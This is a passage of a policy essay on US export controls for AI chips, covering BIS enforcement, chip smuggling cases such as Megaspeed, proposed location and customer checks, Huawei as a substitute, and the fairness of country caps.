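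The two departments' statement gives the official account of the investigation. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents also visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

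According to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026), the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) says the Justice Department requested the pause and that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November. Both accounts could be true, since the lawyer could have complained to one department and another could then have asked for a pause. The official statement does not mention Nvidia's lawyer.

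Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired a US law firm to count its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had checked that Megaspeed did not illegally divert chips to China (CNA, *Nvidia's Huang says dealings with firm in US spy probe were 'normal'*, 2026). BIS has since added companies with Megaspeed in their names to the Entity List, but a listing requires much less proof than a conviction.

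Megaspeed's ownership matters as much as the missing chips. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, its suppliers had needed licences to sell it chips since November 2023, wherever the chips were. Otherwise, it could buy chips for Singapore or Malaysia without a licence and, in general, rent them to Chinese customers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found a network of owners who "may have ties" to China, which does not settle whether the ultimate parent was Chinese.

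### Do controls move the traffic?

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) makes the best-known argument that country-by-country controls leave officials endlessly chasing smugglers. BIS extended its controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because of diversion, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Carnegie expected that controls there would shift smuggling again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America, and that each shift would force another round of controls. Officials tired of "whack-a-mole" might then return to sorting countries into three groups, much like those in the diffusion rule.

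The sequence of events fits this argument, but smugglers may have started in Southeast Asia simply because it had trading companies, new data centres and no licence requirement for most buyers. Gregory Allen, an AI policy researcher, told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before October 2023. If large-scale smuggling had not yet begun, there was little traffic in the Gulf to displace. The October 2023 rules also cut off chips that Nvidia had designed for China, which gave Chinese buyers a new reason to smuggle.

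Trade figures do not establish whether licensing third countries keeps chips out of China. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of those computers may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres quickly, and buyers had reason to stock up before the diffusion rule's compliance date.

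C4ADS has more direct evidence about routes. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They averaged about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. Exports to Vietnam have required a licence since November 2023, so unless all the shipments through Vietnam came before then, the requirement did not close that route. Exports to India did not require a licence, and still don't for ordinary buyers.

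BIS's choice of five countries in November 2026 supports part of Carnegie's forecast. BIS added Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia after smuggling had appeared in the region, and Brazil in Latin America. The commerce secretary can add more countries, which is useful when smugglers move, but BIS has not returned to worldwide licensing. If Carnegie is right that controls displace smuggling, imports of AI servers should now rise in countries such as India faster than data centre construction there can explain.

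Moving to another country is also harder for large smuggling operations than for small ones. A front company that buys one server at a time can open an office in another country within weeks, but a company that wants 50,000 chips needs a plausible data centre, and few countries have enough spare electricity for one that size. Controls on a few data centre hubs could therefore reduce large-scale smuggling even if small shipments found another route.

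### Where smugglers could still have bought chips

Under the diffusion rule, smugglers could still have used the small-order exception, which had a limit of 1,700 H100s a year per buyer. They could also have bought through a company in an allied country, where BIS would normally have heard only about the largest buyers.

Smugglers could also buy chips in the United States, where domestic sales require no export licence. Hao Global, a Texas company, admitted smuggling offences in a case that involved 1,776 H100s by Epoch AI's count. Another case involves a Florida company, Janford Realtor, and 400 older A100s. Both cases concern exports that already needed a licence, and extending the requirement to France or Malaysia would have made little difference to a seller prepared to lie about what it was shipping.

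Carnegie wanted to keep the three groups but lower the small-order limit to about 300 H100 equivalents a year, then double it each year for three years. At 300, a smuggler would need 170 front companies instead of 30 to import 51,000 H100s in a year. After the third doubling, however, the limit would be 2,400, which is higher than the framework's limit, so the proposal would have made smuggling harder mainly in the first two or three years. Carnegie also proposed moving the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland into the favoured group, which would have exempted more buyers from the licence requirement.

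Despite these gaps, the diffusion rule would have covered the largest alleged cases. Megaspeed and the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro indictment each bought far more than 1,700 H100s a year. If the rule had been in force since 2023, their suppliers would have needed licences for most of those chips, unless BIS had approved the buyers in advance. These two cases account for most of the computing power in Epoch AI's table, so the rule could have covered most of the known volume even if it missed hundreds of small smugglers.

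But exporters did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, and much of the $510 million in servers may already have left by then.

### Can BIS check the buyers?

A licence requirement gives officials a chance to refuse a sale, but they need information beyond the buyer's own paperwork. BIS gets much of it from export control officers at American embassies. Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 officers in June 2025 and hoped to have 30. Officers often cover several countries, and dozens of countries have none, according to a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025).

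In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, covering every kind of controlled product. It made only 54 before shipment. Officers abroad carried out about 88% of the checks. If there were 12 officers all year, each averaged roughly 135 checks, which leaves less than two working days per check, including travel and reports.

These checks can also fail. Allen told Congress that smugglers had deceived inspectors who announced their visits in advance. A surprise visit would be harder to prepare for, but BIS usually needs the host government's cooperation to make one.

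The number of licence applications is a separate problem. BIS processed about 30,500 in 2025, taking 62 days on average. It calls this expeditious because the legal benchmark is 90 days and the 2024 average was 60. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compares the 2025 average with 38 days in 2023 and says that some routine applications had stalled indefinitely. The letter partly attributes the delays to the Commerce Department losing about a fifth of its staff. That may explain the stalled cases, but most of the increase in the average since 2023 had already happened by 2024.

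BIS estimated that the diffusion rule would add 800 submissions, less than 3% of its 2025 caseload, but chip licences are harder to review than most. Four departments can ask for more information or propose conditions, and Carnegie describes large applications going through many rounds of questions. If BIS had inspected the buyer in each of those 800 cases, it would have needed about 15 times as many pre-shipment checks as it made for all products in 2025. The country caps would have sped up some decisions, but they would not have helped BIS identify front companies.

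The approved-operator scheme would have removed much of this work. Once BIS had approved Microsoft or Amazon, suppliers could have shipped chips to that company's data centres without individual licences, and officials could have spent more time on unfamiliar buyers. An operator like Megaspeed that applied for a national authorization would have had to name its customers, report any Chinese shareholders and account for its chips twice a year. Investigators later had trouble establishing these facts. But BIS would also have had to conduct long initial reviews, negotiate with governments and read regular reports.

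The November 2026 rule saves BIS more effort on American companies by excluding them in the five countries, but it may create more work on small buyers there because they no longer have the small-order exception.

BIS's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise its funding from $235 million to $450 million and add 290 enforcement agents, according to an article on Mondaq. Another Mondaq article says the number of officers abroad would rise from 25 to more than 65, but that the request includes little for licensing and guidance. At the 2025 rate per officer, 65 officers could make nearly 8,800 checks a year, enough to visit most large chip buyers outside the closest allies. But they would also have to check aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else BIS controls.

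### Why a shipping licence does not stop remote use

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the finished models home. The Malaysian government said it was verifying the reports.

If the account is right, no chip went to China. A licensing officer could have inspected the data centre before the sale and again a year later, and found every server in place both times, without learning that a Chinese developer was renting computing power there. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out this kind of use, which was generally legal. Even a complete end to smuggling would therefore not have cut Chinese developers off from American chips, and it might have led more of them to rent.

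That would still be an improvement from Washington's point of view. A data centre can cut off a customer, and BIS can pressure the data centre, but nobody can recall a server that is already in China. The November 2026 rule tries to use that advantage by tying the chips' licence to how much computing power the data centre supplies to Chinese companies.

### Location checks on the chips

CNAS proposed that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. BIS could require regular proof as a condition of export licences. The checks could use the same kind of timed replies that BIS had suggested to national operators under the diffusion rule, but each chip would also identify itself. This would handle some of the checks that BIS has too few officers to carry out, and would give it much better figures on chips reaching China than anyone can get by counting dealers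 there.

Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, objected that companies were not ready and would get many "false positives", each of which BIS would have to investigate (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Dunlap preferred better paperwork, more end-use checks and tracing chips through the supply chain.

The objection is serious if BIS has to follow up on every chip that fails to report. Suppose a million exported chips are due to report once a month, and one in a thousand fails to because of a fault or a network problem. BIS would get 1,000 false alarms a month, compared with the 1,840 checks it completed in a year. But faults should be scattered across many sites, so if 50,000 chips belonging to one company stopped reporting, investigators would know where to start. Location checks therefore look better suited to detecting bulk diversion than the diversion of a single server.

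Location checks would not cover many chips already abroad unless the designers could add the feature through a software update that owners had to install. A smuggler who never needed another chip from the same supplier could ignore a failed check. A chip in Johor would pass even if a company in Shanghai was using it remotely.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Checks on who rents the chips would address that last problem. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the United States needs a know-your-customer scheme or something similar, both to enforce its existing policies and to learn how Chinese companies get around them. A cloud company already knows who pays the bill and how much computing power each customer uses, but it doesn't always know who is behind the customer.

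Customer checks work best for large jobs. A developer that needs 10,000 chips for several months would struggle to pass as an online shop, even under another name. Smaller customers could divide their rentals among several providers or hide behind a reseller. The checks also depend on the cloud provider being honest, since one set up to divert chips could easily invent customers. BIS would still need location checks or inspections to catch that kind of provider.

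BIS could apply both kinds of check in every country without ranking the countries. However, it would need a legal basis, and CNAS suggests the export licence. A Polish data centre with no significant Chinese customers needs no licence for its chips, so BIS has no licence to attach a location check to.

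## Do caps keep frontier AI among allies or push other countries to China?

Besides preventing diversion, BIS wanted the caps to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries, and to get other governments to accept American security terms in return for chips. This strategy assumed that computing power largely determines who can build and run the strongest AI, that the United States controls its supply, and that countries under a cap have no good alternative and so will make commitments to get more chips. The later assumptions depend on the earlier ones. A government that can buy good chips from Huawei, for example, has little reason to bargain with Washington.

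### Does computing power decide who leads?

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, was one of the rule's main defenders. He explained his reasoning in the podcast interview *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). AI progress needs data, algorithms and computing power, and Heim does not rank computing power above the other two. But a government can withhold it most easily because, unlike data and algorithms, it comes from a physical product, chips.

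In a later RAND commentary, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but thought the United States would keep a more important advantage in computing power. A country with few chips may train one excellent model but be unable to run it for many customers or support several leading developers. The commentary says the United States has roughly ten times as much computing power as China, though the shares in its chart, 77% and 12%, imply a little over six times.

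The Diplomat drew a different lesson from DeepSeek, arguing that a cap of 50,000 chips would not stop a country from building a top model, since DeepSeek had trained its own on just over 2,000 Nvidia chips. The arithmetic supports this. Running at 40% of their rated speed, the 49,901 H100s in a Tier 2 allocation would have needed about two days to perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations required to train DeepSeek's V3. The article understates its case by describing the cap as 50,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, when the allocation was equivalent to about 158,000 of them.

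Heim could accept most of this, since his argument is about the total amount of AI a country can develop and run. Goujon and colleagues add that efficient methods do not remove the advantage of having more chips, because developers with large clusters can use the same methods to build more powerful models.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months in 2026, down from 12–14 months, even though the United States tightened its controls over that period. The newsletter Noahpinion says American models are still better, but notes that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat Anthropic's Mythos on one measure of hacking ability.

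However, China's progress is a poor guide to what a capped country could do. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling implies that China had computing power equivalent to about two million H100s by the end of 2025, or 40 times a Tier 2 country's allocation.

A capped country could also use models trained elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. A company in Kenya could download them and run them on chips bought under the small-order exception. The caps might therefore have kept Kenya from leading in AI without leaving its users far behind.

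### Who controls the supply?

Janet Egan of CNAS, who took part in the same interview as Heim, thinks the supply chain for advanced chips is so narrow and specialised that other countries are unlikely to pay for a second one. She compares it to critical minerals, where the United States and its partners have complained for years about depending on China but have done little to diversify.

American control over chips has been incomplete, though. According to RAND, TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) for Huawei, which had ordered them through a proxy company. Heim estimates that these dies gave China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, or 20 Tier 2 allocations. Chinese companies also stockpiled the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, because news of American restrictions leaked months before they took effect.

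The United States also depends on its allies. Dutch and Japanese companies make essential chipmaking machines, and in early 2025 their governments still let them service machines already installed in Chinese factories, according to Goujon and colleagues. The Carnegie Endowment warned that if Washington restricted chip sales to close allies as well, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse to cooperate on further controls. This risk was a good strategic reason to put both countries in Tier 1, regardless of their record on diversion.

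### Could Huawei have replaced Nvidia?

Before BIS published the rule, officials debated whether Chinese companies would "backfill" orders that American companies could not fill, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). The table compares the two companies' chips by TPP.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number equal to one country allocation |
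|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 63,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 series | 8,000 | 99,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,831 | 49,901 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 13,200 |

The 950 series has a lower TPP than the older 910C. But TPP doesn't measure memory, and the 950DT version has faster and larger memory for running trained models.

On these figures, matching 100,000 B200s would take about 290,000 910Cs, close to Heim's estimate of 300,000. The real gap may be wider. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) cites reports that the 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance when running models, less than its TPP suggests. Nvidia also has better software. CSIS, using Epoch AI's data, counted only two models built with Ascend chips among 263 whose hardware was known.

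CSIS also cites a SemiAnalysis projection that China would produce 1.8 million Huawei 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025. Depending on the mix, these would be equivalent to between 500,000 and 1.4 million H100s. American companies were expected to deploy 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone.

That was far too few to supply all of Tier 2, but matching a single country's allocation would have taken only about 63,000 910Cs, or 3.5% of the projected total. Beijing might have spared that many for a government it wanted to win over. It could not have spared enough for Malaysia, where half of the 2027 capacity suited Nvidia's newest chips. If operators had planned to fill that half with GB300s, replacing them would have taken more than four million 910Cs, over twice the projected total. The countries the cap was likely to restrict most therefore had no adequate substitute. Huawei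 could have supplied smaller countries more easily, but most of them were unlikely to reach the cap.

Huawei still could not meet demand in China in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). It had raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60%, citing a shortage of components. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, with a combined total processing performance (TPP) about 1.6 times a Tier 2 country's allocation. Leading Chinese laboratories still relied largely on Nvidia chips for training.

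The Associated Press reports in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China. Eric Xu of Huawei has said the same about Ascend sales, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei's lead in China is weak evidence that it could win customers in other countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before US controls shut it out. By the time the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 there, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, a pressure Nvidia did not face in Brazil.

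China may also export AI chips despite a shortage at home, because Beijing is backing a campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad and may value influence there more than domestic sales. Huawei plans to sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027 and another in 2028. The country allocations ran until the end of 2027. The claim that capped countries had no good alternative might have held for most of that period, then become doubtful as BIS was setting new limits.

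### What countries bought without caps

Few Chinese AI chips seem to have gone to Tier 2 countries since BIS dropped the caps. In early 2025, Goujon and colleagues found that Huawei was building data centres abroad, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none had the hardware for AI applications. In September 2026, Huawei was still "exploring" markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. The best-known case is still Malaysia's Skyvast project, with eight Ascend chips.

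Chip sales after the rule's rescission cannot show whether its caps would have pushed Tier 2 countries to Chinese suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote in 2025 that events were about to test this and other claims by critics. But a country that can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford has little need for Huawei's, so its continued purchases from Nvidia do not show what it would have done under a cap. Huawei also had few chips to spare, and the May 2025 guidance made it legally risky to use them. Any of these factors could explain the lack of Huawei sales. A large Huawei sale to Egypt would not prove the critics right either, because the caps were no longer in place.

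### Gradual drift

Barath Harithas, who wrote the CSIS analysis, agrees that Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia in the short term. He worries more that Tier 2 countries would slowly reduce their dependence on the United States. They might pool their computing power, rely on open models and design simpler chips for particular industrial tasks. He compares this with China's push for self-sufficiency after the US sanctioned Huawei and ZTE. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) also predicted that the rule would encourage the roughly 150 Tier 2 countries to build computing systems without American technology.

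This would be difficult and expensive. If India designed a chip as powerful as the H100 and TSMC made it, the chip would probably fall under US law and could count against India's allocation. Less powerful chips could escape the controls, as Harithas's proposal for simpler designs implies. But Egan's comparison with minerals suggests that governments are slow to pay for independence while their existing supplier is still selling to them. A gradual move away from US suppliers seems plausible for India or the Gulf states over a decade, but much less plausible for countries that would never have reached the cap.

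For many Tier 2 customers, the nearest substitute was an American cloud company. Harithas expected the owners of half-empty data centres in these countries to lease space to approved American operators. Customers would then build their systems around Nvidia's software and find it expensive to switch. That makes a turn to Huawei less likely, but Heim acknowledges that such countries would get computing power without chips of their own, possibly with more conditions attached.

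The Foundation for American Innovation is less hostile to the rule than Brookings. It credits export controls with slowing China down, but expects China eventually to produce enough AI chips to compete around the world. It therefore wants the United States to promote American chips, cloud services and models abroad while it still leads, a policy it calls "full-stack diffusion". Defenders of the caps can agree that the lead may not last, but they would use it to get security commitments while buyers have no other supplier. The foundation would put more effort into winning long-term customers. The diffusion rule tried to do some of both by exempting small orders and approved operators from the caps.

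### One general rule or separate deals?

The United States had traded chips for commitments before it had caps. In 2024, the Emirati company G42 sold its investments in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and formed a partnership with Microsoft to get Nvidia chips. BIS obtained this large concession by requiring licences, without capping the UAE's total chip imports. But the negotiations took months, and the Biden administration failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government.

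Heim saw the diffusion rule as a more efficient way to get similar commitments, with published terms instead of private negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in May 2025 that separate deals would overwhelm the government and lead to either a backlog or poor bargains, such as chips in exchange for soybean purchases.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* notes that the chips "did not flow" to the Gulf at first. This delay did not spread to dozens of other countries, because most of them no longer faced a licence requirement to negotiate over.

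A general rule would probably have secured commitments in more countries, mainly from companies. A larger country allocation was of little value to governments like Poland's, but a company planning a large data centre in Jakarta or São Paulo had a good reason to accept the security conditions in return for a national operator's quota. The lack of government assurances by May 2025 is weak evidence of what a lasting rule would have achieved, because governments had reason to wait for the new administration's policy.

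The separate deals brought investment pledges that the diffusion rule did not require. Their detailed terms have not been published, so it is impossible to tell whether they also protect the chips better.

Published terms are useful only if they last, and BIS abandoned the diffusion rule after four months. But restrictions imposed without published terms can be less predictable. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in Lawfare that on 12 June 2026 BIS directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. BIS cited a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring the models to any foreign person anywhere. Until Anthropic restored access on 1 July, customers in Japan had no more protection than customers in Brazil.

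Discretion lets officials respond quickly to new risks and is less likely to cause public offence. Egan points out that countries with control over a supply chain normally use that control in private. BIS published its terms, which let companies plan ahead but also publicly ranked Poland below Spain.

### Who decides how much computing power others may have?

The Diplomat objects to the aim of the caps as well as their likely effects. BIS set out to keep most of the world about a generation behind in a technology that could transform both work and warfare. Heim replies that most countries had never planned to build a cluster of 100,000 chips, so the caps would change little for them. Harithas thinks this misses the point, because forbidding a country to compete is different from telling it that it was never going to win.

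Giving every Tier 2 country the same allocation was also unfair, because it came to one H100 for every 28,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta.

Defenders can point to controls on nuclear materials, which also treat countries unequally. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. It argues that export controls on the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction have helped make catastrophes rare.

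The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker precedent for the caps than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because countries without nuclear weapons joined the treaty voluntarily. They gave up the right to acquire such weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Tier 2 countries had not agreed to the caps, and BIS did not limit computing power inside the United States. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's nuclear test in 1974, is closer because its members set conditions for their exports without needing the buyers' consent. But AI chips have far more everyday uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them harms buyers more.

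*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international "Secure Chips Agreement" that would mostly not restrict small amounts of computing power. Even China could gain more access if other countries could verify its assurances. The paper concedes that large importers such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits, but the agreement would give them a reason for the limits and a way to relax them.

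Defenders also argue that if a powerful model could help someone make a weapon, it may be safer for fewer countries to be able to train one. The Diplomat answers that people can misuse existing models, and that this danger will grow whether or not other countries are slightly behind the United States.

A cap could still gain time, which was one of BIS's aims, but it would gain less each year. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, explains that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once a developer has demonstrated it, so more people can afford it and enforcement becomes harder. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations at first, and this number halves every year. A full Tier 2 allocation of H100s could train the model in about two months at the start and, two years later, in about two weeks.

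The risk of misuse also does not explain BIS's choice of countries. BIS offered no evidence that a Portuguese company was more likely to misuse a model than a Spanish one. A terrorist group might steal a model or download an open one without a large cluster anywhere. The fairness objection is therefore stronger against how BIS chose and ranked countries than against limits on very large clusters in general. Heim also thought Tier 1 was too rigid and wanted BIS to set conditions for joining it.

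### Sorting by company, use or cluster size

Some critics wanted to improve the tiers without abolishing them. The Carnegie Endowment proposed raising India's allocation and ending the 7% limit on American operators, which it thought added little to security. Harithas suggested larger allocations and faster approvals for a new "Tier 2A" of countries that had invested heavily in data centres and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. These changes would have helped Malaysia and India, but the extra tier would also have given governments another classification to dispute.

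Suppose a French company in Paris, a Polish company in Warsaw and Microsoft in Abu Dhabi each wanted a cluster of 200,000 H100s in 2026. Under the diffusion rule, the French company could have bought the chips without a licence. The Polish company would have needed a national authorization and would have had to wait until July for a large enough quota. Microsoft could have used its universal authorization only if it had the equivalent of about 2.9 million H100s worldwide.

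If BIS sorted by company, it could treat the French and Polish buyers alike and look at their owners, partners and security. This would address much of the worry about Chinese control without insulting Poland. BIS already does something similar with its headquarters test. However, even a well-run company cannot protect its chips from a government that seizes them. New companies would also be at a disadvantage to established ones like Microsoft because they have no record.

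Sorting by use would help most with remote access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers had reserved much of the computing power under five- to seven-year contracts. These rentals were legal at the time, even in data centres inside the United States, so moving the chips to an allied country would not have stopped them.

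As an alternative to the rule's protections for model weights, CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) recommended requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. A bank in Zurich renting 500 chips would not face this check. The November 2026 rule takes a similar approach to Chinese customers, but its threshold is far below frontier scale.

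If BIS sorted by cluster size, as officials reportedly considered in early 2026, all three buyers would face the same conditions. This would address the concern about frontier training better than a national cap, which also counts small clusters that have nothing to do with frontier training. But BIS would have to restore a worldwide licence requirement, raise the threshold as clusters grew and decide when several linked sites counted as one. As Heim notes, export controls also do not cover chips that stay in the United States. An identical cluster in Texas would be exempt, so part of the fairness objection would remain.

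An international agreement might address that objection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes one modelled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate their controls on weapons and sensitive technology. National agencies would consider the type of chip, the buyer, the intended use and the quantity. Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, however, and they include Russia but not Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. An agreement among the main chip-producing countries would be easier to reach, but would again leave most buyers without a vote.

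Under any of these approaches, it is still hard to check what happens after a sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume officials can verify who uses chips and detect groups of weaker chips that together match a restricted cluster, but provide no way to do either. Sorting by company requires knowing the real owner, and sorting by use requires honest reports from the cloud provider. Sorting by country has one practical advantage, which is that location is much easier to establish.

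BIS could combine the approaches by checking companies and large customers everywhere and limiting total computing power only where the host government is the concern. CNAS made a similar proposal, which would have kept limits resembling caps only for countries able to overtake the United States in AI, and named the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. That would have spared Poland, India and Malaysia but restricted the two governments that were offering Washington the largest investments.
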